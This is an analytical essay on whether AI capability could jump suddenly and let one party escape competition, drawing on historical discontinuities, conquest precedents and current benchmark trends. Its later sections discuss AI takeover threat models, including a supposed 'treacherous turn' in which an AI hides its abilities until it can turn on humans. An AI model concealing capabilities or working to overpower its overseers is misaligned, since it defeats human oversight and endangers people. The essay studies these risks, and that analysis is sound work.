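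Lags of this kind can hide a jump, however. *How far behind is open-source AI? (2026)* measures an open model's lag as the time since a closed model, one that its developer keeps on its own servers, first reached the same score. In June 2026 the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51, level with a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60, and the lag doesn't measure how long open models would take to reach that score. If one company's model suddenly scored 200, the lag would still be 3.4 months that day, and people would have to wait to learn how large the company's lead was.

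Something like this happened on a small scale in April 2026, when AISI recorded some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since it began testing. The jumps came from two companies' models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so each company still had a close rival. In May, Amodei estimated that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that rivalled the best American ones on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Those benchmarks didn't specifically measure hacking, so Amodei may still have been right, but the general lead had clearly narrowed.

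Some of this catching up comes from distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a stronger model's answers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a model made by Alibaba. They could keep using the answers they had collected without going back to OpenAI.

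A model distilled from another doesn't acquire all of the original's abilities, and its developer still needs plenty of computing power. An American official told Reuters that large-scale distillation was the main reason for China's progress, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, along with better engineering, algorithms and data. Moonshot's Kimi K3 supports the second view, since distillation contributed relatively little to it, if anything, according to Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation*. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that the borrowing goes both ways, and that prominent American developers have built products on Chinese open models.

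These followers have stayed within months of the leaders on much smaller budgets. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese companies Minimax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Hardware alone therefore probably doesn't secure a long lead currently.

But the leading companies have made themselves easy to imitate. They sell access to their models, which lets rivals train on the models' answers, and they announce what they have achieved. Davidson thinks OpenAI made systems like o1 much easier to build just by announcing it with a graph showing that it did better when it had more computing time to answer. A company that kept its best model for its own use would give away far less and might stay ahead for longer than any of these lags suggest, but it would need another way to pay for its computers.

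## What does the history of technology show?

Today's AI developers are months apart, so one party would probably need a capability jump, or very fast growth, to get out of everyone else's reach. Records of past technologies give some idea of how often jumps happen and, in a few famous cases, what people have managed to do with a sudden advantage.

### How often does technology jump?

AI Impacts made the most thorough attempt to count jumps, in an investigation published in 2015 and last updated substantially in 2020. The researchers collected about ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty on their website and searching for images of graphs with sudden bends. They then looked for measures with usable records, such as the pounds of cotton one worker could clean in a day. They left about fifty suggestions unfinished or unexamined. The final collection had 38 trends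 in about 21 areas, including the spans of bridges and deaths from syphilis.

The atomic bomb is a good example of how AI Impacts measured the size of a jump. Engineers rate an explosive by how many kilograms of TNT would do the work of one kilogram of it. Early gunpowder scored about 0.5 and the best chemical explosive of 1942 scored 1.85, so the record had doubled roughly every 600 years. The first atomic bombs scored about 4,500, some 2,400 times the previous record. That is just over eleven doublings, which would have taken almost 7,000 years at the old pace. *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* treats the earlier progress as exponential. If progress had instead followed a straight line through the same two points, the bomb would have been almost four million years ahead of the trend.

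Of the 38 trends, 20 had at least one jump of ten years or more, and 12 (32%) had one that was both large (a hundred years or more) and robust (a clear break with a well-established trend). Ten events produced all of these large, robust jumps:

| Year | Event | What jumped | Size in years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | height of the tallest structure | 8,500 |
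| 1858 | steamship *Great Eastern* | size of the largest ship | 400 |
| 1858 | first transatlantic telegraph | speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,100 |
| 1866 | second transatlantic telegraph | speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,300 |
| 1918 | Paris Gun | greatest height reached by a man-made object | 230 |
| 1919 | first non-stop transatlantic flight | speed of crossing the Atlantic | 350 |
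| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | longest bridge span | 130 |
| 1945 | atomic bomb | explosive power per kilogram | 7,000 |
| 1957 | first intercontinental missile | speed of sending a weapon across the Atlantic | 500 |
| 1987 | a new ceramic superconductor | warmest temperature for superconduction | 140 |

On an older page, AI Impacts called the base rate of sudden jumps "extremely low", but its researchers had verified only about five cases by then. Grace revised that view in *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), saying that jumps were more common than she had thought, "though still not that common". On average, a trend had a large, robust jump about once in a thousand years, but such jumps accounted for 14% of all the progress. The two AI trends, chess and image recognition, had no jump equal to even ten years of progress at the previous rate.

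Some of the jumps happened when steady progress passed a threshold. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but none could set a record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. The first to do it, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best ocean liner. Grace calculates that if the Wright brothers' first aeroplane had had the range, it would have been only about six years' progress ahead of the liners. Similarly, an unpowered missile has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the ocean, so the first one to succeed was bound to beat the aeroplanes by a wide margin. Anyone who had been following the speed of rockets could have predicted this. If AI progress works in the same way, a jump in a widely watched measure, such as a company's profits, might come after years of visible progress on a test that only specialists follow.

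Jumps also tend to come with a change of pace. Fifteen of the trends sped up or slowed down sharply at some point, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 discovery and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. Grace calls this pattern a quick observation that somebody should check. If it is right, progress may rarely continue at its old pace after a jump, and a lead of a few months would be a bigger advantage after a jump than before it.

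Most of the ten events gave no one much power over others. The Paris Gun threw shells about 26 miles into the air, roughly two and a half times the previous record in AI Impacts' data, but it could only hit a target as large as a city, and Germany lost the war that year. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it never filled its holds and lost money for years. The atomic bomb and the intercontinental missile mattered far more, but the Soviet lead in missiles was short. The United States first launched its own, the Atlas, in the same year as the Soviet Union.

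### Why do the estimates differ?

AI Impacts went looking for jumps, so its 32% is at best a loose upper limit for technology in general. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, tried to avoid this problem in *A prior for technological discontinuities*. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of histories of technology, whose editors presumably weren't thinking about jumps, and judged each one mostly by reading its entry. He found a jump in 19 of them, a possible jump in 13 and probably none in 18. He rated 12 of the jumps as big, including those in aviation, printing, aluminium and radar, which gives a base rate of 24% for big jumps.

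The two percentages measure different things. Sempere judged whether a jump was "big" by its importance, with no minimum number of years. He guessed that about a third of his big jumps would pass AI Impacts' tests, which would leave 4 technologies in 50, or 8%. An AI Impacts researcher replied that AI Impacts had examined seven of the technologies Sempere rated big and found a jump in three. That proportion is slightly higher than Sempere's guess, but seven cases are too few to support a firm conclusion.

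AI Impacts and Sempere disagree about printing. AI Impacts had figures for book production only every fifty or hundred years, and points in a record that sparse are often a century ahead of the trend. Book prices fell sharply after the printing press, but they had apparently fallen about as sharply not long before, when paper replaced parchment. So AI Impacts didn't count printing as a robust jump. Sempere thinks a test that leaves out the printing press is probably excluding real jumps because their records are poor. His complaint is fair, but his own method is prone to counting false jumps, since someone interested in jumps will probably find one in a short history of any technology.

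The choice of measure matters at least as much. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words. It was about 2,100 years ahead of the trend for a short message, but a ship was faster for anything over about 1,400 words. Total communication capacity across the Atlantic, which AI Impacts tracked from 1956, grew smoothly. Whether there appears to be a jump also depends on the assumed shape of the trend. The ship *Great Eastern* was 400 years early if ship sizes had been growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years early on the steeper curve that fits the Royal Navy's ships.

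AI Impacts found most of its jumps in features of products, such as the size of a ship or the firing rate of a gun. These trends averaged 4.6 jumps each, and the other trends 0.7. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that progress is smoother on the things people care about most, because people search hard for improvements and there are plenty of small ones to find. For example, Sempere tentatively counted the type of transistor that made modern chips possible as a big jump, but the cost of a calculation kept falling at much the same rate when it arrived in 1959. Companies and states care a great deal about power over other people, so by this reasoning such power should jump less often than a test score.

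The 24% and 32% figures cover a technology's whole history, or as much of it as anyone has recorded, so neither is the chance of a jump at the moment that matters for AI. Sempere found that jumps came an average of 88 years after 1750, or after the technology began if that was later. He turned this into a chance of about 1% a year for a technology that jumps at all. If between 8% and 24% of technologies ever jump, a particular technology has only about a 1% to 2% chance of jumping in a particular decade. For AI, Sempere raised the estimates to a 30% chance of jumping at all and, if it does, a 2% chance each year, while admitting that he had no principled method for doing so. Together, these give a chance of between 5% and 6% a decade. These figures are only a starting point, because AI may differ from other technologies, especially once it does the research itself.

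One reader of Sempere's post thought the exercise was nearly useless. The reader argued that with enough digging in the archives, almost anything looks continuous on some graph, and that what matters is whether the change was sudden for the people who had to respond to it. European ships improved gradually over centuries, but the Aztecs saw none of the earlier models. This is a good point about the consequences of a jump but a weaker reason to ignore base rates, since rival AI companies are much more like neighbouring shipbuilders, who could see the earlier models, than like the Aztecs.

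### The American nuclear monopoly

The atomic bomb was the largest jump of modern times on AI Impacts' list, and for four years only the United States had it. According to *How Have Nuclear Weapons Evolved Since Oppenheimer and the Trinity Test?* (Park, 2023), the Manhattan Project took three years to develop a bomb, and the United States used one in war within weeks of the first test. The Hiroshima bomb had the power of about 15,000 tons of TNT and the Nagasaki bomb about 21,000. Japan agreed to surrender within days. The Soviet Union had declared war on Japan in the same week, and historians still disagree about whether the bombings or the Soviet entry into the war did more to end it.

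The jump to nuclear weapons was so abrupt partly because people thought of them late. A few years before 1945, most physicists didn't think such a weapon was possible. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* concludes that the bomb was already worth building when people discovered it, so there was no period in which several countries made small, weak versions. An atomic nucleus also holds vastly more energy than a chemical bond, which made a weapon of intermediate power unlikely.

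But the United States had very few bombs. By one count, it had built nine by the end of its 1946 tests and exploded five, leaving four with a combined power of about 80,000 tons of TNT. In the Second World War, the Allies had dropped some 2.7 million tons of bombs on Europe, and Germany had fought on until foreign armies occupied it. The comparison understates the atomic bomb's power a little, since a single aeroplane could now destroy a city. Even so, four bombs could not have defeated a country the size of the Soviet Union. The stockpile grew to roughly fifty by the middle of 1948 and to well over a hundred a year later.

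The bombs were also expensive. AI Impacts estimates that, at 2014 prices, each additional bomb cost about $17,000 per ton of TNT equivalent, while TNT itself cost about $10,000 per ton. Including development, the first nine bombs cost about $111,000 per ton. The evidence is thin, and the price of TNT leaves out the other costs of a conventional bomb, but there is no sign that destruction suddenly became cheaper. If an AI was far more capable than earlier systems but each copy needed a whole data centre, its owner might be in a similar position for a while, with an AI nobody else had but too few copies of it.

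The United States did not get its way with the Soviet Union despite its monopoly on the atomic bomb. Between 1945 and 1949, Stalin's government put communists in power across most of Eastern Europe and rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy. In June 1948 it closed the roads and railways into West Berlin. The Americans moved bombers to Britain as a warning, but an airlift of food and coal saved the city, continuing until after Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949. The bomb may have discouraged him from shooting down the transport planes or invading Western Europe, but he might not have done either anyway. The threat of using it was more believable as a response to an invasion than as a way to make him give up land his army already held.

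Stalin's army was a large part of the reason. It could probably have overrun much of Western Europe while American bombers were still attacking Soviet cities, and the Americans had sent most of their soldiers home. The bombers also needed bases in other countries to reach their targets. In May 1949 a committee of American officers concluded that the planned atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. Three months later the Soviet Union tested its own atomic bomb.

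The bomb also did not free anyone from American law. In 1946 Congress transferred control of atomic weapons from the army to a civilian commission, and President Truman still had to win an election in 1948 to stay in office. The generals who had run the project depended on Congress for money and on thousands of employees to do the work, and the bomb gave them no power over either.

All this counts against the idea that a very large jump in one ability is enough for a decisive strategic advantage. It is weaker evidence about an AI that is good at many things. Unlike a bomb, a sufficiently capable AI might be able to design a better bomb, find a way round a shortage of uranium and persuade a foreign government to lend an airfield. The monopoly is also a poor test of what was possible, because the American government never tried to use its advantage fully. A more ruthless government with the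 same bombs might have gained more from them.

### The conquests of Mexico, Peru and the Indian Ocean

Kokotajlo thinks people overestimate how strong a party must be to take over, often assuming it must be stronger than the rest of the world combined. As counterevidence, *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) describes three conquests by very small forces, all within about thirty years.

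Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people. Cortés took the emperor hostage in the capital, Tenochtitlan, then had to fight his way out when the city rebelled. In May 1521 he returned with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, and they captured the city. Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, ambushed the emperor at a meeting and gave orders through him, although the Spanish took another forty years to put down the last resistance. Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and by 1513 he had seized a string of important ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, in some battles from opponents with more cannons.

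The invaders' technology was better, but not overwhelmingly so. In a talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo pointed out that their guns took two minutes to reload and that many of the Spaniards swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. He attributes much of their success to experience. The Portuguese had been capturing ports along the African coast for generations, and Pizarro could copy Cortés, while the Incas had never dealt with anyone like Pizarro. He also thinks conquest is largely a matter of diplomacy. The invader wins a small battle, gains allies from it, uses them in a bigger battle, and never fights everyone at once.

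Several readers, including Matthew Barnett, replied that the Spanish conquests succeeded mainly because of disease. Smallpox reached the Inca empire before Pizarro did. It killed the emperor, his heir and much of the court, which started the civil war that was under way when the Spanish arrived. It also swept through Mexico between Cortés's flight from Tenochtitlan and his return. In most of Africa, where disease did not help them, Europeans made few conquests until the late nineteenth century.

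Kokotajlo answered that disease played no part in Afonso's victories. He also argued that even if smallpox had cut the American empires' strength by 90%, the Spanish would still have beaten opponents a thousand times their size, instead of ten thousand times. Barnett didn't accept this calculation, because a society that has lost most of its people and its leaders can no longer organise the survivors. Kokotajlo added a caveat about "times of chaos & disruption" to his essay, then withdrew it after reading three history books. Barnett seems right about Peru, where the epidemic killed the people who gave the orders. The Indian Ocean is better evidence for Kokotajlo, but Afonso was taking ports, which is much easier than conquering an empire.

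Cortés's local allies also weaken the precedent. Kokotajlo himself says that 98% of Cortés's army was native, so the two armies that met at Tenochtitlan may have been about the same size. The other peoples of Mexico combined against the Aztecs, whom they took to be the strongest party, as weaker parties are expected to do, but the Spanish later broke their treaties with these allies and ruled them all.

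The most useful lesson of the conquests for AI is probably that a party with a small share of the world's computing power may never have to face everyone else together. A government that feared a rival state more than it feared its own AI might give that AI a great deal of power, much as the Tlaxcalans joined Cortés against the Aztecs. Alliances also limit the party that relies on them. For years after the conquest, the Spanish governed largely through local nobles and the existing tribute system, and the Tlaxcalans kept a favoured status.

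The conquerors remained vulnerable to rivals from their own countries. Cortés had gone to Mexico illegally, and a Spanish force twice the size of his own landed to arrest him. He beat it in a surprise attack and recruited the survivors, but he had no special advantage over other Spaniards, who had the same horses and steel. Pizarro's men fought each other in a civil war, and Afonso's rivals at home had him demoted. In Shah's terms, there was a wide gap between the Spanish and the people they conquered, but almost none among the Spanish themselves. So the conquests are a better precedent for AI systems in general overpowering humans than for one AI, or one company, escaping from all the rest. Kokotajlo similarly expects that AIs could conquer the world while competing fiercely with each other. *Cortes AI risk and the dynamics of competing conquerors* also uses the comparison, but warns that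 it assumes attempts to align AI fail and competing AIs emerge.

It is also doubtful that the conquests followed a jump at all. AI Impacts records one in 1493, when Columbus's second voyage crossed the Atlantic at a speed 1,465 years ahead of the trend, but doesn't count it as robust. The gap between Spain and Mexico had built up gradually while neither knew that the other existed. AI companies, by contrast, watch one another closely, hire one another's staff and test one another's products. A secret project could recreate some of that isolation, but only while it stayed secret.

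### Longer lists of precedents

Other writers on superintelligence have added many more cases. A few thousand Normans and their allies won the Battle of Hastings in 1066 and then replaced England's ruling class. In 1644 a Ming general let the Manchus through the Great Wall to help him against rebels, and they stayed to rule China. In 1917 the Bolsheviks seized Petrograd's telephone exchanges, bridges and railway stations, and presented larger parties with a government already in place. The East India Company was a trading firm when Robert Clive persuaded the commander of the Bengali army to change sides at the Battle of Plassey in 1757. It later won the right to collect Bengal's taxes and came to rule much of India with its own army.

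These cases show that a small party can come to rule everyone else by winning control of a few things they all rely on. They don't show how often this happens, because such lists include only parties that succeeded. They leave out trading companies that never went beyond trade and plotters who were arrested before they could act. AI Impacts' sample has the same fault, but it at least counts the trends that never jumped. Asked about conquistadors who failed, Kokotajlo guessed that between six and twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. Japan is the clearest counterexample. Kokotajlo thinks that the technological gap between Japan and the Western powers in the 1850s was at least as large as the one between the conquistadors and the people they conquered, but Japan avoided conquest by copying Western industry and weapons.

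Technology played little part in several of these cases. The Bolsheviks, for example, had the same rifles as everyone else. More recently, OpenAI's board dismissed the company's head, Sam Altman, in November 2023. More than 90% of the staff threatened to resign, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman was back within five days. The board had the legal right to remove him, but too many people depended on him for the decision to last, so oversight failed without any jump in capability.

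Constraints eventually stopped some of the people on these lists. Napoleon lost to a coalition of most of Europe. Roman senators murdered Julius Caesar in the kind of secret plot that Hobbes described. The British government took control of India from the East India Company in 1858, a century after Plassey. The Company had become far too strong for its Indian neighbours, but never stronger than the British state, which had granted its charter and could withdraw it.

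These winners were also all human. They had to eat and sleep, they grew old, and they were no more intelligent as a group than the people they defeated. The nearest thing to a precedent for a large difference in intelligence is the relationship between humans and other animals. Animals cannot hold people to a bargain, and whether a species survives now often depends on what people decide to do with its habitat. But humans gained that position over many thousands of years, and no animal designed them, tested them or had a chance to switch them off.

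## Is AI more likely to jump than other technologies?

Sempere guessed that AI has a 5% to 6% chance of a jump per decade, starting from the record of other technologies. Yudkowsky and others think AI differs from those technologies in ways that make a jump much more likely. Several years before ChatGPT, AI Impacts reviewed eleven arguments for expecting a jump around the arrival of AGI and found none convincing, though it called the question open. One of them, that AI will improve itself, is a large subject of its own. Most of the others concern the nature of intelligence or the way people build and use software.

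### Before or after general AI

People who expect a jump often fail to distinguish between two predictions. In *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities*, Garfinkel (2020) calls them "sudden emergence" and "explosive aftermath". Sudden emergence means that AI systems matter little until somebody builds one that can do almost anything a person can. Explosive aftermath means that AI improves extremely fast once artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The wiki entry *Sudden emergence* describes the first idea as a jump to AGI rather than from it.

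The sudden arrival of general AI and rapid improvement afterwards could each happen without the other. AI might take over one kind of work after another for thirty years, then improve rapidly once it learns to do AI research. Or somebody might unexpectedly build general AI next week, and it might then stay at human level for decades.

Garfinkel is especially doubtful about sudden emergence. In the interview with Lempel and colleagues, he described a more gradual path in which AI systems can do a few more human tasks each year and individual systems handle a wider range of them. By the time one system can do everything a person can, it is already far better than people at most tasks, and many other very capable systems exist.

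A single AI model can already write software, translate and prove theorems, though it still does badly at some things that people find easy. The purest form of sudden emergence, in which general AI arrives in a world that has hardly used AI, is therefore no longer possible. But a jump could still take the best models from their present level to a far higher one.

### From apes to humans

Humans and chimpanzees had a common ancestor about seven million years ago, which is recent in evolutionary terms. Humans have since built spacecraft and nuclear bombs, and chimpanzees have not. Yudkowsky takes this as evidence that a fairly small change to a mind can make an enormous difference to what it can do.

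Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains the argument in terms of brain size. The number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and again between chimpanzees and humans. The first increase made little difference, but the second led to science and cities. Similarly, OpenAI's GPT-3 had about a hundred times as many parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns) as GPT-2. Companies might repeat that increase several times with modest results, then repeat it once more and produce a model that nobody could control.

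Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for skill at science or technology, so a simple change could produce a huge improvement. Astral Codex Ten compares this to a company that makes brilliant products but has no salespeople. Its sales leap when it finally hires some, but only because it had neglected something obvious for years. AI companies, by contrast, constantly look for anything that would make their models more useful, so they should find the easy improvements early.

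AI Impacts gives much the same reply and adds that people may owe their success less to their individual brains than to language, which lets a group keep and share what each member discovers. It also doubts that extra hardware could produce a sudden gain, because companies would already be using as much hardware as they could if it made such a difference.

Yudkowsky partly accepted Christiano's point, agreeing that AI progress should look somewhat different from evolution's because AI developers are aiming for generality. But he noted that evolution didn't select humans for science either, and brains that evolved for chipping flint and outwitting other people turned out to be general enough to design a nuclear power station. He saw no strong reason to expect developers to first build a system with most of a human's generality but a tenth of the impact.

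Christiano's argument is the stronger one for abilities that companies can test and sell, but it is weaker for abilities that nobody is measuring. The comparison with apes also gives reason to doubt that gradual progress is reassuring, because intermediate species did exist. *Homo erectus*, probably with language but without mathematics, spread across much of the Old World, and this did nothing to help chimpanzees catch up.

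### One key insight

If intelligence depends on one simple idea, whoever finds it might gain all the capabilities of intelligence at once. AI Impacts lists some reasons to think intelligence does depend on such an idea. Evolution found intelligence fairly quickly, and the kinds of thinking used in the board game Go might be nearly all a person needs for many other intellectual tasks. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things, yet jumps have still been rare. If today's methods already contain the key idea, the main thing missing is hardware, which usually grows steadily.

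Yudkowsky draws his examples from inventions that worked only after somebody understood something new. The Wright brothers didn't succeed by making a failed aeroplane's wings four times as long. A year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency used 95% of the same ideas and handled a tenth of the transactions.

These inventions appeared suddenly but were not powerful at first. The Wright brothers' longest flight in 1903 lasted under a minute. Bitcoin began running in January 2009, and more than a year later somebody paid 10,000 bitcoins for two pizzas. Anyone who wanted to copy either invention had years to do it. The atomic bomb is a much better example for Yudkowsky, because the first one could destroy a city.

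AI has produced jumps in narrow fields. Astral Codex Ten counts AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, and AlphaFold as clear breaks with what came before. AI Impacts asks how hard anyone had been trying before such jumps. When a rich laboratory takes up a problem that a few small teams have been working on, a leap is not very surprising. It would be more surprising in general-purpose AI, where several of the world's richest companies already compete.

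### Many copies

Training an AI model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. A company that has trained its first human-level AI could therefore use the same machines to run a huge number of copies. The company could gain the equivalent of a generation of engineers within a week, rather than the twenty years a country needs to raise and educate one.

AI Impacts thinks this argument is confused. Almost every product, especially software, is expensive to develop and cheap to reproduce. A company that writes a better audio player can put it on millions of computers in a day, but each of those computers already had a slightly worse one, so the improvement is small.

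In the same way, millions of copies of a new AI model will usually replace millions of copies of the previous one. Copying makes a jump bigger only if the new model is already far better than the old one. It then makes the jump much bigger, because the owner doesn't have to train each copy separately.

### Do slightly worse versions always come first?

Most of these disagreements are about a principle that Christiano defends. If people can build something impressive this year, they could probably have built a slightly less impressive version last year, and that version would still have been useful.

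Christiano turned the principle into a forecast about the world economy, which currently doubles about every 25 years. He expects a four-year doubling to finish before the first one-year doubling starts. Annual growth would rise from about 3% to about 19% before it reached 100%, which would give people several very strange years to see what was coming. He gives a fast takeoff roughly a one-in-three chance.

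Yudkowsky doubts that the economy would show warning signs before AI became dangerous. Governments can take years to approve a self-driving car, for example, but an AI that meant to destroy the world would not wait for approval. The AI might also hide its abilities until it was ready to turn on humans, which is known as a treacherous turn. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an AI whose IQ starts at 200 and doubles every six months. If it needs an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that would kill everyone, its best plan is to seem harmless for the year it takes to get there.

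Neither objection requires a capability jump. In both cases the AI passes through every intermediate level, but other people don't benefit from the earlier versions or don't notice them. Another Astral Codex Ten example illustrates this with honest AI and no regulation. An AI's IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. The year it goes from 5 to 15, the result is a paper in a minor journal. The year it goes from 66 to 200, society changes completely, even though the rate of progress is the same.

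Yudkowsky also believes that AI will jump on any scale, because building a true general intelligence is like building the first atomic bomb, which could not have been preceded by a slightly worse one. He and Christiano mostly exchanged examples on this question. Christiano cited the Industrial Revolution, ships and chess programs, and Yudkowsky cited bombs, aeroplanes and apes. Astral Codex Ten points out that anyone can get the answer they want by choosing the right analogy. For example, someone could compare AI to a tiger because both are dangerous, then conclude that AI will be fast because tigers are. Yudkowsky would prefer to argue about how AI will improve itself.

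Christiano's principle that a slightly worse version exists is an argument against escape only if somebody other than the leader owns that version.

### Skills that pay off only together

Steady progress can produce a sudden result, as it did when aeroplanes gained the range to cross the Atlantic. The same can happen when a task needs several skills at once. Suppose a job has twenty steps and one mistake ruins it. An AI that gets each step right 80% of the time finishes about 1% of these jobs. At 90% it finishes 12%, at 95% it finishes 36%, and at 99% it finishes 82%. An employer might find AI useless for years and then, quite soon, find that it can do most of the work.

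AI Impacts replies that people respond to thresholds of this kind before they reach them. If a gun were worth a hundred times more once its bullets travelled at just over 500 metres a second, gunmakers would spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to make one. Bullet speed might then jump, but the much better gun would also be much more expensive, so value for money would not jump.

Customers can also use an AI's strengths before it has every skill needed to replace a person. By the time self-driving cars are safe enough to replace human drivers, they may be far better than people at noticing cyclists. But human drivers already use computers to find their way, so navigation will not suddenly improve when self-driving cars replace them. AI Impacts admits that this doesn't work for every skill, because a computer's speed is little help while a human still has to turn the wheel.

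Researchers argued about a similar effect in language models in 2022 and 2023. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) collected abilities that small models lacked and larger ones suddenly had. On simple arithmetic, for instance, the smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero, but a version with 13 billion parameters did much better. The paper called such abilities "emergent" and argued that nobody could have predicted them by extending the small models' results.

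Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of the leaps in language models' abilities came from how researchers scored the tests. An answer with one wrong digit earned no credit. When Schaeffer and his colleagues gave partial credit for close answers, the same models improved smoothly with size.

The arithmetic is the same as in the twenty-step job. The smooth curve didn't help anyone who needed the whole sum to be right, but it allowed a developer who measured the right thing to anticipate the ability, while an outsider who tried the model now and then could not.

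### What the trend lines show

Most of these arguments predate today's AI models, whose progress researchers now measure closely. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, publishes the best-known measurements. It gives AI models a large set of mostly software tasks and estimates how long each task would take a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's "time horizon" as the task length, in human expert time, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time.

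From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon of the best AI models, meaning the length of the tasks they can do as measured by how long those tasks take a person, doubled about every seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the series in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models can now do tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. Progress is now roughly twice as fast, but the trend shows no sudden jump.

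Epoch AI's capability index comes closer to showing a jump. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress. For three of the measures, including the index, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Grace noticed the same combination of a jump and a change of pace in older technologies.

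The jump was small. The best model in June 2024 scored 130 on the index. In September, o1-mini, OpenAI's first reasoning model to top the index, scored 136.6. Ordinary models had been gaining six points a year, so by AI Impacts' formula o1-mini jumped ahead by ten or eleven months of progress at the earlier rate, or between three and thirteen months given the uncertainty in its score. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that scored 139.7.

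Even this modest jump may have been partly a lasting increase in the rate of progress. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI dated the acceleration to April 2024, five months before o1-mini came out. New record-holders appear only every few months, so it is hard to tell a one-time jump from a shift to faster progress.

GPT-4 had a longer lead than any reasoning model has had. It scored 126 in March 2023, compared with about 113 for OpenAI's previous model, and no other company's model beat it for nearly a year. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls this lead a record. OpenAI gained customers and fame from it but remained subject to the law and to competition.

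None of this comes near the ten years of progress that AI Impacts requires for a moderate jump, but that standard may be too strict for a technology that improves so fast. When the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, one year of progress multiplies it by ten, and ten years would multiply it by ten billion. A one-year jump would take the best model from a week's work to ten weeks' work. By the earlier arithmetic, a year is also about the lead that a party with a fifth of the world's computing power would need to match everyone else combined. So a jump far smaller than ten years could still matter if one party kept it to itself.

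The scales also have problems. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 of METR's tasks and found that thirty-minute tasks are barely harder for AI models than two-minute ones. Raising a model's time horizon from three minutes to thirty is therefore much easier than raising it from thirty minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A small improvement in that easier range could look like a jump on the chart. METR also considered its measurements above 16 hours unreliable until it added longer tasks, and most of the human completion times for the new tasks are estimates.

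A more basic objection is that the charts measure the wrong work. Epoch AI found no acceleration on its fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning puzzles. The other three mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data from OpenAI and Google on the tasks their own staff give to AI. Models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long.

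METR's update also found that models do better on work that can be checked than on work that requires judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful.

Someone who expects a jump could argue that if judgment is the last skill AI lacks, adding it might suddenly let AI make full use of all the others. But judgment also seems to be improving gradually. Faisal reports that a year earlier METR would have rated every model "clearly below the bar" at designing tests, while Anthropic's Opus 5.5 has now reached "borderline above the bar".

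### Smooth inside the laboratory, sudden outside it

Most of these scores are for released models, and a company's staff see better models before the public does. For example, OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, so its employees had seven months to get used to the model before the public saw it.

Suppose a laboratory's best model doubles in capability every 3.6 months, but the laboratory releases a model only once a year. Its customers will see no change for twelve months and then a model about ten times as capable as the last, even though its engineers saw steady progress.

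Anthropic's Mythos Preview may be a real example of a jump. When Anthropic announced it in April 2026, it was well above the trend of the company's earlier models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; "RSI" is recursive self-improvement) discusses a graph that adds models Anthropic had not released. A reader who saw only the public models could argue that there was one step at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace, but the graph with the unreleased models shows a sustained acceleration.

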